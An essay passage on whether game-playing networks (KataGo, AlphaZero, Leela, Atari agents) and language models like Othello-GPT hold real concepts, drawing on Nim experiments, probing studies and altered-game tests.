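Suppose KataGo leaves a ring undefended and will certainly lose the ring and the game. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and KataGo wrongly estimates the chance of losing at 1%, it values the move at 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. It would give the move the same value, and play it, if it correctly estimated the chance of losing at 100% but valued this particular kind of loss at 0.98. KataGo's value prediction is a single number, so we can't separate it into the chance of a loss and the value placed on that loss.

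Image classifiers have the same problem. Shah and colleagues mention one that learned to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which all the wolves were in snow. It then labelled any animal in snow a wolf. They describe this as a goal of detecting snow, but one could just as well call it a bad concept of a wolf. Langosco and colleagues accept that the distinction is difficult for systems that learn to match given answers, but think it is clearer for systems that act. For those, capability roughly means understanding how the environment works, and the goal corresponds to the reward. KataGo acts, but it learns its value prediction from the results of finished games, much as a classifier learns from labels.

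KataGo, however, provides more evidence than a classifier does. When its search reaches the end of a game, it uses the real result under the rules instead of the network's estimate. The code therefore fixes the value of a loss, which is never 0.98. Only the estimates for unfinished games are learned. Search seldom reaches the end, so the network still has a great deal of influence. But for the complete program, the fixed scoring is a stronger reason than the late correction to say that the goal was winning.

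The ownership predictions are also useful here because they carry no judgement about whether an outcome is good or bad. If the network had correctly predicted that the ring would die but not counted this as bad, it should have predicted that the opponent would own those points. Wu found that closing the ring led the network to rate the doomed stones as likely to survive. KataGo doesn't use the ownership output to choose its moves, so that output may not reflect what the value prediction relies on. But both come from the same network and go wrong in the same positions, which suggests that both involve a mistake about the ring.

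*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a language-model agent moving around a grid. It recovers the agent's internal map and plans using probes, which are simple models trained to read information from a network's activations. It then tests whether the agent's actions make sense given that map. By that standard, KataGo's play was reasonable, because defending a ring would waste a move if the ring were safe.

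So a faulty concept is the better explanation for KataGo as a complete program. For the network without search, the two descriptions lead to different predictions only if one could change its judgement of the ring without changing anything else. Correcting that judgement should make the network defend the ring if its mistake is about whether the ring is safe, but if it has a different goal, it should still let the ring die.

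## Does it happen in games other than Go?

Nobody can write down exactly what a Go network should compute when it evaluates a large group, so it is hard to measure how far KataGo's rule is from the right one. The right rule for Nim, a children's game, fits in one sentence, and a few lines of code can check every move a network makes.

### The rule of Nim

The counters lie in several heaps. The players take turns removing as many counters as they like from any one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. To find out who is winning, write each heap's size in binary and add the numbers without carrying, so that a column totals 1 if it holds an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5 this gives:

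| Heap | In binary |
|---|---|
| 3 | 011 |
| 4 | 100 |
| 5 | 101 |
| Sum without carrying | 010 |

The total, known as the nim-sum, is 010 in binary, or 2. If the nim-sum isn't zero, the player to move can win by making it zero. Here the only way to do that is to take two counters from the heap of 3. That leaves 1, 4 and 5 (001, 100 and 101), with an even number of 1s in every column. The opponent's move changes exactly one heap, which leaves an odd number of 1s in at least one column, and the first player can then restore zero. The empty board also has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps restoring zero takes the last counter.

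### AlphaZero's method on Nim

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) wrote their own version of AlphaZero for Nim so that they could compare its choices with the correct ones throughout training. Like the original, it learned only by self-play. The smallest board had heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the larger ones added heaps of 11 and 13. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory as it goes. In theory, an LSTM can track perfectly whether a count is odd or even.

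| Heaps | Possible positions | Visits per move | How often the value prediction had the right winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | About 50% |

The policy also got worse as the board grew. With five heaps, its top-ranked move was correct much more often than a random move, but with seven there was almost no difference.

The five-heap network's score of 90% doesn't show that it had learned the rule, because a program that always predicted a win would score the same. Whatever the first four heaps hold, exactly one of the ten possible sizes of the fifth makes the nim-sum zero, so the player to move is losing in only 10% of positions. Unlike such a program, the network did recognise some lost positions, including the one that the best opening move leaves. On seven heaps, always predicting a win would be right in about 94% of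 all positions, so if Zhou and Riis drew their test positions evenly, the seven-heap network hadn't even learned that the player to move usually wins.

Individual positions show how narrow the network's knowledge was. At the start of the five-heap game, it gave 97.9% to the winning move, which takes the whole heap of 9. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, only two counters away from the start, it gave 97.4% to taking eight counters from the 9, which loses. The only winning move is to take seven. (The two 5s cancel, and 1 and 3 add to 2 in binary without carrying, so the last heap has to become 2.) Based on the published percentages, the search tried this move only once in 65,536 visits and about nine times in four million.

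Meanwhile the program kept getting better at beating earlier versions of itself, although on seven heaps it stopped improving after about 420 rounds of training. Zhou and Riis therefore distinguish two kinds of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result from the starting position against any opponent, while an expert finds the best move in every position.

Suppose a board has one heap of two counters and a hundred heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two, after which every move can only take a single counter. A program could learn to win every game from this starting position by memorising one move, and still be unable to tell which player is winning when shown 57 heaps of one.

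### Why the rule is hard to learn

In Nim, when every heap holds one counter, the player to move wins if the number of heaps is odd. If you can't see whether one place on the board still has its counter, you can't work out the winner from the rest, so a rule that checks 19 of 20 places does no better than a coin toss. In Go, half the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead. A rough rule for Go therefore wins more games than no rule, and training can refine it gradually.

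Self-play adds another difficulty because it labels every position in a game by who went on to win, even if the loser was winning at that point and made a mistake later. Early games are nearly random, so many of those labels are wrong. Zhou and Riis had found in earlier work that with a modest share of wrong labels, a network could only guess whether a moderately long string contained an odd number of 1s.

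Two further experiments on the five-heap board tested whether the rule was to blame. In the first, a table with a separate entry for every position replaced the network. The table eventually chose the correct move about 80% of the time, roughly twice as often as the network. In the second, the network remained, but each player had their own heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, and the network learned it within ten rounds of training.

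These experiments are good evidence that the nim-sum causes the trouble, but they cover only the smallest board, where the table predicted the winner no better than the network did. Zhou and Riis say they were not trying to prove that AlphaZero's method can never master Nim. They did not test transformers or much larger networks.

A network can represent the rule, so the difficulty is in learning it through training. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) sets a network's weights directly instead of training them. On three-heap Nim, a check of every possible reply found that this network never loses from any of the 448 positions where the player to move can win.

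Riis's follow-up, *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games* (2024), looks for ways around this bottleneck. One is to give the network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose the heaps are 1, 4 and 5, with a nim-sum of zero, and the opponent cuts the 5 to 2. In binary, that heap has changed from 101 to 010, flipping all three digits. The right reply flips the same three digits in another heap, turning the 4 (100) into 3 (011). A player can find this reply by looking only at the heap that changed and one other. According to *NIM*, Riis's web page about this work, a network that receives a single position tends to stay near chance, while one that receives two can learn this reply.

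A program with that trick would win every game in which the opponent had to move from a nim-sum of zero. Given heaps of 3, 4 and 5 and no record of earlier moves, it would have no basis for choosing a move. It could have a perfect record having learned only how to keep an advantage, without being able to tell which player has one.

### Exact answers in Go and chess

Most of Go is far too complicated to solve, but some endgames can be solved. When secure stones divide the board into separate areas, a solver can work out each area on its own and then compare them, much as Cohen says people do with separate fights. In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to grade KataGo on 22 published puzzles in which White, to move, can win by exactly half a point. They also tested it on versions of the puzzles with clearer borders between the areas, and on two larger sets of easier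 positions. The percentages below give the share of a strong KataGo network's moves that kept the best result.

| Positions | Number | Without search | With 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original puzzles | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Puzzles with clearer borders | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfectly played games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Simplified versions of one puzzle | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

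The larger sets are easier partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves, while the original puzzles have one or two. A much weaker KataGo network found 40% of the original answers without search and 43.6% with a small search, so a small search helps mainly when the network already favors promising moves.

As Husna and Müller raised the search limit to 102,400 visits, the strong network's success rate first rose and then began to fall. In one puzzle with a single winning move, nearly all the visits after the first 25,600 went to a losing move. In another, KataGo found a winning move with a modest search but dropped it after a longer one. It gave winning and losing moves similar chances throughout.

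Husna and Müller trace many of the mistakes to long corridors of territory whose values are nearly equal. KataGo hasn't learned to rank them correctly and often prefers a simple capture worth slightly less. Its concept is only mildly approximate, since it knows roughly what each area is worth, but in these puzzles an error of half a point can lose. Playing against the solver with 500 visits a move, it kept the win in 90.8% of games that began from the 126 positions. Husna and Müller didn't test people, but a beginner would be unlikely to do well on these puzzles, so the failures are very different from losing a ring.

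Strong programs for other games make similar mistakes. Husna and Müller describe earlier tests of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero, against databases of perfect endgame play. More training and deeper search helped, but some endings with only five pieces were still far too hard for it. In the board game Awari, two top programs that people had thought almost perfect chose a correct move 82% and 87% of the time.

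Zhou and Riis also gave Leela a chess position in which the pawn moves work like a small game of Nim. Its policy gave 50.4% to a losing pawn move and 20.7% to the winning one. But its value prediction already rated the winning move higher, with a 90.3% chance of winning against 18.4% for the losing move, and the search corrected the policy after three positions.

However, in a position from a real game against the chess program Stockfish, Leela missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after examining more than a million positions. A conventional chess program, which works systematically through the replies, would typically find it almost immediately. Zhou and Riis picked these examples as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often Leela makes such mistakes.

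### Breakout with a raised paddle

Video games make it easy to change one thing and leave the rest alone. In Breakout, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, trained agents on the ordinary game and then changed the layout without training them further.

When the researchers raised the paddle by a few pixels, an agent trained with a standard method, A3C, averaged 0.60 points, though its results varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 20. With a wall in the middle of the screen, it averaged 9.55. The researchers don't give its score on the unchanged game, so we can't say how far its score fell.

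Their own system, the Schema Network, scored 36.33 on the ordinary game, 41.42 with the raised paddle and 35.22 with the wall. It learns small rules of cause and effect between objects, such as what happens to a ball beside a paddle, and these apply wherever the paddle is. It then plans backwards from the reward.

The comparison isn't quite even, because the Schema Network received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture. When A3C received much of the same information, its score improved to 11.10 with the raised paddle but was only 8.00 with the wall. So the list of objects explains at most part of the difference.

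### Pong and easier games

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. The computer opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Delfosse and colleagues found in 2024 that trained agents relied on the opponent's paddle to decide where to move their own. Maps of which parts of the screen mattered to the agent had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made its play look sensible.

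For *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), Blüml, Tatai and colleagues changed 17 Atari games, mostly in ways meant to make them easier or leave them about as hard. In Pong, for example, they made the opponent stand still while the ball travelled towards the agent, which should make the game no harder for anyone who watches the ball. They also had volunteers practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15 and then play the changed version.

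The table gives scores before and after each change for agents from two common training methods, PPO and IMPALA, and for the volunteers.

| Game | Change | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | Opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15.2 → −12.2 |
| Freeway | All cars stopped | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 | 17.7 → 35.8 |
| Kangaroo | Enemies removed | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
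| Frostbite | Ice blocks lined up and still | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved three pixels | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Breakout | Paddle and ball coloured red | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8.4 → 10.3 |

The PPO agent played Pong well against a moving opponent but lost heavily when the opponent stopped moving. It still did somewhat better than random play, which scores about −20.6. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, the agent did far worse when there was no traffic.

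The volunteers did better on the changed versions of 13 of the 15 games, but some of the improvement is probably practice, since they were beginners and always played the changed version last. A person losing at Pong by 15 points also had much more room to improve than an agent near the top score. According to the sample instruction page for Freeway, players were also told that the cars had stopped. And with 128 people spread over 15 games, the average for each game is rough. But none of this explains why a well-trained agent's performance would collapse when a game gets easier.

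### Missing concepts and unfamiliar pixels

Turning the paddle and ball red doesn't change how Breakout works. An agent that fails afterwards may have a good rule for bouncing the ball but be unable to find the ball on the screen. That would be a failure of vision, which is weak evidence about whether the agent understands the game.

In the boxing game from the same study, IMPALA's score fell from 94 to −3 when Blüml and colleagues coloured its boxer red, but stayed at 94 when they swapped the boxers' starting positions. Another agent received only masks that marked where the objects were, without their colours. Its score stayed at 96 when its boxer turned red but fell to −65 when the boxers changed places. IMPALA had learned something about boxing that worked from either side but depended on the colours, while the other agent's way of boxing worked without the colours but from only one side.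 Changing only the colour or only the positions would have made one agent look far more capable than the other.

The failure in Pong is closer to the ring failure. The ball and paddles were familiar to the PPO agent, but it went wrong because it judged the ball's height from a stand-in rather than from the ball itself. The stand-in nearly always works in ordinary Pong, so training gave the agent little reason to watch the ball. This fits an approximate concept better than a missing one, because the agent was still estimating the right quantity.

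Agents playing Kangaroo may have learned a different goal. The player is a mother kangaroo who has to reach her baby, and can also earn points by punching monkeys. Blüml and colleagues say that agents put fighting ahead of the rescue, and both agents in the table scored zero without the monkeys. Unlike the CoinRun agent, though, these agents had received points for what they preferred. The zero scores could also mean that they had never learned the way to the baby.

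Nim on seven heaps is the clearest case of a missing concept. The network did as badly in familiar-looking positions as in strange ones, and it had no rule that worked in most positions but failed in a few. It wasn't superhuman, since anyone who knows the nim-sum would beat it. The best evidence that self-play can miss a concept entirely therefore comes from a weak program, and it doesn't show that a program as strong as KataGo has the same kind of gap.

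Some agents coped with the changes, which is also evidence against blaming the failures on learning from rewards in general. IMPALA's average over all the changed games stayed above the level of expert human players, although it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that people also played. In Pong, a PPO agent that received masks of the objects instead of the full picture fell from 18 to 12 when the opponent stopped moving, while the ordinary PPO agent fell to −15. Both agents had learned from the same rewards in the same game, so much of the difference in what they learned came from what they could see.

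## Do strong game programs contain human concepts?

The network that failed at Nim was a weak player, so we can infer little from its failure about the concepts in strong programs. Several teams have looked inside networks that play chess, Hex and Go well and found many ideas that people teach to beginners, although these networks learned from self-play rather than human games.

### Reading a concept from the activations

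Each layer of AlphaZero's chess network turns a position into 16,384 numbers, its activations. A probe is a simple formula that estimates some fact about the position, such as whether a king is in check, from those numbers alone. Researchers leave the network as it is and fit only the formula, which is usually a weighted sum:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Here the z's are the activations. Fitting sets the weights w and the constant b so that g comes as close as possible to the right answer over many positions. The researchers then try the probe on new positions and score it with

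r² = 1 − (the probe's total squared error) / (the total squared error of always guessing the average)

A probe that does no better than guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

The formula has to be simple because every fact about a chess position follows from where the pieces stand, so a complicated probe could compute the answer without the network's help. A weighted sum can compute so little that a high score suggests the network had already computed most of the answer. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked this by also fitting probes to the raw board, to the network's activations before training, and to random answers. A high score on either of the first two controls would show that a probe can succeed without anything the network learned. Probes for the random answers scored zero everywhere.

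Even a probe that passes these checks shows only that the information is in the network. A chess network has to keep track of where the kings are, so a probe could probably tell whether White has castled even if castling didn't affect which move the network chose. To find out whether the network uses a concept, researchers have to change the relevant activations and see whether its moves change too.

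### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

McGrath's team included Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion. The team took many concepts from the evaluation formula of Stockfish 8, including material (the value of each side's pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. They wrote another 116 themselves, such as forks, pins and details of pawn structure. For each concept, they fitted probes to every layer of the network at many points during its million training steps, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

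Many concepts were hard to read from the network until about 32,000 training steps, then quickly became much easier. Around the same time, AlphaZero's openings changed from nearly random moves to standard ones. The longer preprint, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that by 64,000 steps a probe ten layers into the network could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75.

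The researchers also worked out how much each kind of piece contributed to AlphaZero's value prediction. After 128,000 training steps, these contributions were close to the values beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. Material was important early in training, and king safety and mobility became much more important from about 32,000 steps.

Kramnik came to a similar view from the games alone, before seeing the other results. He thought that the version at 16,000 steps had only a crude idea of what the pieces were worth, while the version at 32,000 steps had a solid grasp of it. The later version won all 100 games between them. He thought the main improvement by 64,000 steps was in king safety.

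Probes could barely detect some concepts, including the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop. This may be because the fitting method penalised probes for using many activations, and a concept that involves pawns all over the board may need many. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that the program lacks a concept.

Stockfish's imbalance score adjusts for particular combinations of pieces. Probes could detect it in AlphaZero's early layers but not in the last one, and it had almost no weight in AlphaZero's evaluation. McGrath and colleagues did not alter any activations, and they say their results show correlation rather than causation.

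A second training run from a different random start produced much the same concepts. This gives some support to the idea that good learners converge on the same basic concepts, at least when they share a design and a training method. But the runs did not agree on everything. In the Ruy Lopez, a well-known opening, one version gave a particular knight move a probability of 92.8% and another gave it 5.5%. People consider that move and its main alternative about equally good.

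### Acting on a concept before a probe can read it

In Hex, two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and each tries to connect their two opposite sides. The simplest useful pattern is the bridge, two stones with two empty cells between them. If the opponent takes one of those cells, the owner can take the other, so the stones are effectively connected. The bamboo joint in Go works the same way.

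In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) tested a strong Hex program, trained by AlphaZero's method, on nine such concepts. They fitted probes using 2,500 artificial boards per concept. As a control, they rearranged the cells in the same way on every board, which kept all the information but destroyed the patterns. They counted only a probe's improvement over this control.

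They also built 100 test positions for each concept. In the positions for the bridge and the other connecting patterns, the program would lose unless it used the concept. By the end of training, it could use all of these patterns to win. Its test results began to improve about halfway through training, earlier with search than without. The probe results began to improve later still, but both sets of results levelled off near the end.

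Lovering and colleagues suggest that the search finds these concepts first, by looking ahead, and that the network then learns them by training to predict the search's choices. If so, the complete program can act on a concept that its network has not yet learned. This may also explain why KataGo's network might not learn about rings this way, since threatened rings seldom came up in self-play and the search often missed the danger when they did.

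The program did worse with dead cells. A cell in Hex is dead if filling it with either colour can't affect the result, so a player who understands this has no reason to play there. The fully trained program still made these useless moves in 25% of the relevant tests, and the probes also detected these concepts less well.

In one position where the program was certain to win, it took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. This does not necessarily mean that it lacks a beginner's concept, because a player who is already winning loses nothing by wasting a move, and the training reward did not favour quick wins. AlphaGo's slack moves follow the same pattern. Lovering and colleagues designed the other tests so that ignoring the concept would lose the game, which makes those results easier to interpret. They did not test whether damaging the network's representation of a concept would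 make it play worse.

### A network that looks ahead without search

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, including Russell, ran that kind of test in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024). They studied Leela Chess Zero with its search switched off, so the network chose each move in a single pass. It still had a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network is a transformer with separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so they could interfere with the activations for one square at a time.

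A network could play this well by recognising patterns in the current position or by working out what will happen next. To test which Leela does, the team started with 900,000 puzzles and kept about 22,500 that Leela solved but a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should influence its decision to move the knight, even though the rook hasn't moved there yet.

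For each puzzle, the team made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activations for one square of the changed board into its calculation for the original board. They measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela gives that move.

In layer 10, copying the square where the player's second move would land lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a 50% probability to 13%. The changed square and the landing square of the first move also had large effects, as expected. The most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

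The team also blocked the flow of information between squares. One connection in layer 12 often passed information from the landing square of the second move back to that of the first. Setting the strength of this connection to zero, one of about 1.5 million such numbers, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In longer puzzles, the team blocked information about what the moved piece could do from its new square. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of cases, while similar changes elsewhere had little effect.

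A probe identified the player's second move in 92% of the puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network. The probe alone would show only that the future move could be read from the network, but the interventions make it good evidence that Leela uses that move.

However, Jenner and colleagues used only puzzles that Leela solved, and chose them because they were likely to require looking ahead. The results don't show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions, and the team did not work out the full procedure it follows.

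Later work suggests that the look-ahead ability is real but uneven. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that Leela could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and consider more than one line of play, but that this varied greatly with the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner's tests on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead had failed there or been overridden. It concludes that preferences learned in training can override look-ahead. A network may therefore work out the right idea and still play the wrong move, so a mistake doesn't prove that the network lacks the concept.

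### The ladder in Leela Zero

The clearest result of this kind in Go is Du's ladder experiment, in which copying a single channel produced most of the change in Leela Zero's preferred move. Du chose Leela Zero over KataGo partly because Leela Zero had to learn about ladders from the stones alone. Du reports in *Inside the Mind of a Superhuman Go Model* that the channel appeared almost as early in the network as it could, given how many layers information needs to cross the board.

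Leela Zero's judgement of ladders depends on a specific part of the network that responds to the right feature. A collection of memorised positions would not explain this. But the experiment behind this finding covers only one feature of a ladder, on boards chosen to isolate it.

Commenting on Du's work, Wu described an older, smaller network trained only to predict the next move in human games, not scores or results. Some of its activations still formed a map that a Go player would recognise as territory. The evidence consisted only of visualisations, with no test of whether the network used the map. The network also learned from human games, unlike AlphaZero.

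### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

These studies all looked for concepts that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ones that people might not have. They compared the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred with continuations it had rejected, and searched the activations for a direction v with

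v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. Here z⁺ stands for the activations along the preferred continuation and z⁻ for those along a rejected one. A direction like this represents something that AlphaZero's plan tends to increase. (They reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids.) Of the directions that fitted, they took the one with the smallest total weight, which keeps the number of activations involved low.

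The researchers filtered the candidate concepts in two stages. They first tried to teach each concept to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions involving it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed 27.1% of those left because activations from human games could account for them about as well as, or better than, activations from AlphaZero's own games.

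Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. They each received three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They solved the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's continuations, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or described the concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
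| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Results improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this a standard error of 0.12, but the changes they report imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The gain is still unlikely to be pure chance, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error suggests.

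The study had no comparison group that studied unrelated puzzles, so some of the gain may have come from learning to expect strange moves or from easier puzzles in the second set. Schut and colleagues mention both possibilities and call the study a proof of concept. Also, an answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. An earlier version of the work, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), notes that after the training, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then picked a different one.

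The earlier version also tested whether AlphaZero uses the concepts this method finds. For strategic themes that already had names, the researchers shifted AlphaZero's activations slightly in the concept's direction. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme, and the gain was larger for directions that identified the theme more accurately.

### Is this more than human understanding?

In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first put it on g5, so that Black would attack it with a pawn on h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the black king. Three moves later, White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still be better, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on h7.

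Provoking a weakness is an old idea in chess, and strong players know that a queen is sometimes worth giving up. The combination of the two surprised the grandmaster. Schut and colleagues suggest that AlphaZero gives less weight to material than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. If they are right, AlphaZero uses familiar ideas but judges better than people when to apply them, so its superhuman skill doesn't necessarily reflect an alien kind of understanding.

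The study could hardly have found more alien concepts, because it kept only those that another network could learn quickly and then tested whether people could learn them too. If a concept had been beyond human understanding, nobody would have solved its puzzle, but the same result could have come from a badly chosen concept. The study also tested novelty by comparing games, so a plan that seemed new may be one that grandmasters understand but avoid because it is too hard to calculate during a game.

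### Can a network have these concepts and still lose its rings?

Leela Zero has a mechanism for judging ladders, yet it misjudges rings as badly as KataGo does. Du had thought that a strong Go network would need to represent how many liberties a group has, whatever the group's size, shape or position. The ring attack suggests that a network can become superhuman with a less general representation.

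The studies and the attack also select opposite kinds of positions. Jenner and colleagues excluded every puzzle that Leela failed, because they wanted to know how it succeeds, whereas an adversary learns to reach positions where its victim fails. A network with a sound concept for most positions and a bad one for a few would do well in a study like Jenner's and lose to an adversary.

Ordinary probing would probably miss the fault as well. Suppose the number of liberties varies between groups with a variance of 4, and one group in a thousand is a ring that has three liberties but that the network counts as having 12. The squared error for the ring is 81, which adds only 0.081 to the average over all groups. A probe that read the network's count perfectly would then score

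r² = 1 − 0.081 / 4 ≈ 0.98

and anyone would conclude that the network knows how to count liberties. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge this problem in their preprint. A probe may have found something that merely goes along with the human concept, and testing it on more positions of the same kind won't reveal the difference.

Wu mentioned another concept in Leela Zero that seems to work only where training covered it. In training, White's compensation for moving second was always 7.5 points, but people can set smaller amounts by changing two of the network's inputs. As Wu remembered it, the smaller networks then gave fairly sensible outputs, while some of the later and larger ones gave nonsense. A person who understands why White gets 7.5 points could easily adjust to a compensation of three points.

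This evidence makes it hard to maintain that programs trained by self-play have only a stock of patterns and no real concepts. KataGo could still lack the concept of a safe group, since the change at layer 26 when a ring closes doesn't show how the network judges a group. But an approximate version of that concept would not be unusual in a network of this kind. The evidence fits Russell's milder remark, that the programs may have fragmentary approximations to the concept, much better than his claim that they never learned it.

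## Does the claim hold for language models?

Russell made a stronger claim about language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, than about Go programs. In the same 2023 interview with The Innovator, he said that language models "probably don't know anything at all", and that people assume they have knowledge because they write excellent English. Their training rewards them only for predicting the next word of a text. Russell said "probably" because nobody really knew how the models worked, but he suspected that they find the most similar passages in their training data and adapt them.

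His example came from a friend, Prasad Tadepalli. A model answered correctly that an elephant is bigger than a cat. When asked next which of the two is not bigger than the other, it answered that neither was bigger. Nobody who knew the animals' sizes would give both answers. But the second question is odd, and its wording is close to the usual phrase for two things of equal size, so the model may have completed that phrase even though it had the sizes right.

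No one seems to have published a test of current models on that exact question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions meant to be easy for people. The models almost always solved the logical deduction problems, the category in which people made the most mistakes.

Kelly and colleagues also mention that in 2026 AI helped to make formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which concerns prime numbers. The Riemann proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

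A program that only adapted old passages could hardly have proved something that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century, so it is no longer plausible that language models know nothing. Proofs are good evidence of what a model can do at its best but, like KataGo's wins, they don't reliably indicate how often it gets something simple wrong. The checker rejects every wrong attempt, so a model can fail many times and still finish with a correct proof.

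### Othello from lists of moves

Russell also said that language models "don't know there is a world" behind the words. Researchers can test this using a board game as a small world, because they know exactly what is on the board.

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A new disc turns over any line of enemy discs between it and another disc of the player's own colour, and a move is legal only if it turns over at least one. To know which moves are legal, a player has to keep track of the discs' colours, which change many times during a game.

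*Emergent World Representations* (Li et al., 2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "A4", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. In one version, the training games consisted of random legal moves, so the model learned which moves were legal rather than which were good.

The researchers used probes to read the colour of each square from the model's activations. When they changed the activations so that the probes read a different board, the model's predictions shifted towards moves that were legal on that board. As with Leela's look-ahead, the intervention is good evidence that the model uses this information about the board.

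*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the board was easier to read from the model than it had seemed. A simple probe did poorly at classifying discs as black or white, but well at classifying them as belonging to the player to move or the opponent. The model had the concept of the board in a slightly different form from the one people would write down.

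Researchers still dispute whether this amounts to a single model of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*). The models also learned very similar features, as we would expect if good learners converge on the same concepts.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, agree with earlier work that found only "bags of heuristics" inside an Othello model. In this view, the model has many local rules instead of one procedure for updating the board. One rule might flip the disc on B4 when a disc is played at A4 and C4 already holds one of the same colour, while separate rules handle the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

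Vafa and colleagues further trained an Othello model to write out the whole board. It often got the board wrong, but the legal moves on its incorrect board frequently matched those on the real one. The model seemed to recover "enough of" the board to do what its original training required.

Their study also contains evidence for the other side, because predicting moves had clearly taught one transformer a lot about the board. After learning to predict moves, it could be trained to judge which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for a transformer that started from scratch.

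A large set of local rules can produce a representation of the board that a probe decodes correctly, as long as the rules cover the positions in the test. The disagreement between the two sides therefore matters only for positions the rules don't cover.

### Two routes to the same corner

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, devised a test that needs only a model's predictions. The test checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same situation. For example, two different orders of moves can produce the same Othello board, and a model that tracks the board should predict the same legal moves after both.

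Checking whether each predicted move is legal is a much weaker test. Vafa and colleagues imagine a version of Connect Four with seven columns and 1,000 rows, in which the players drop discs until the grid is full. A column is legal until it fills up, so a program that picks columns at random picks a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the board.

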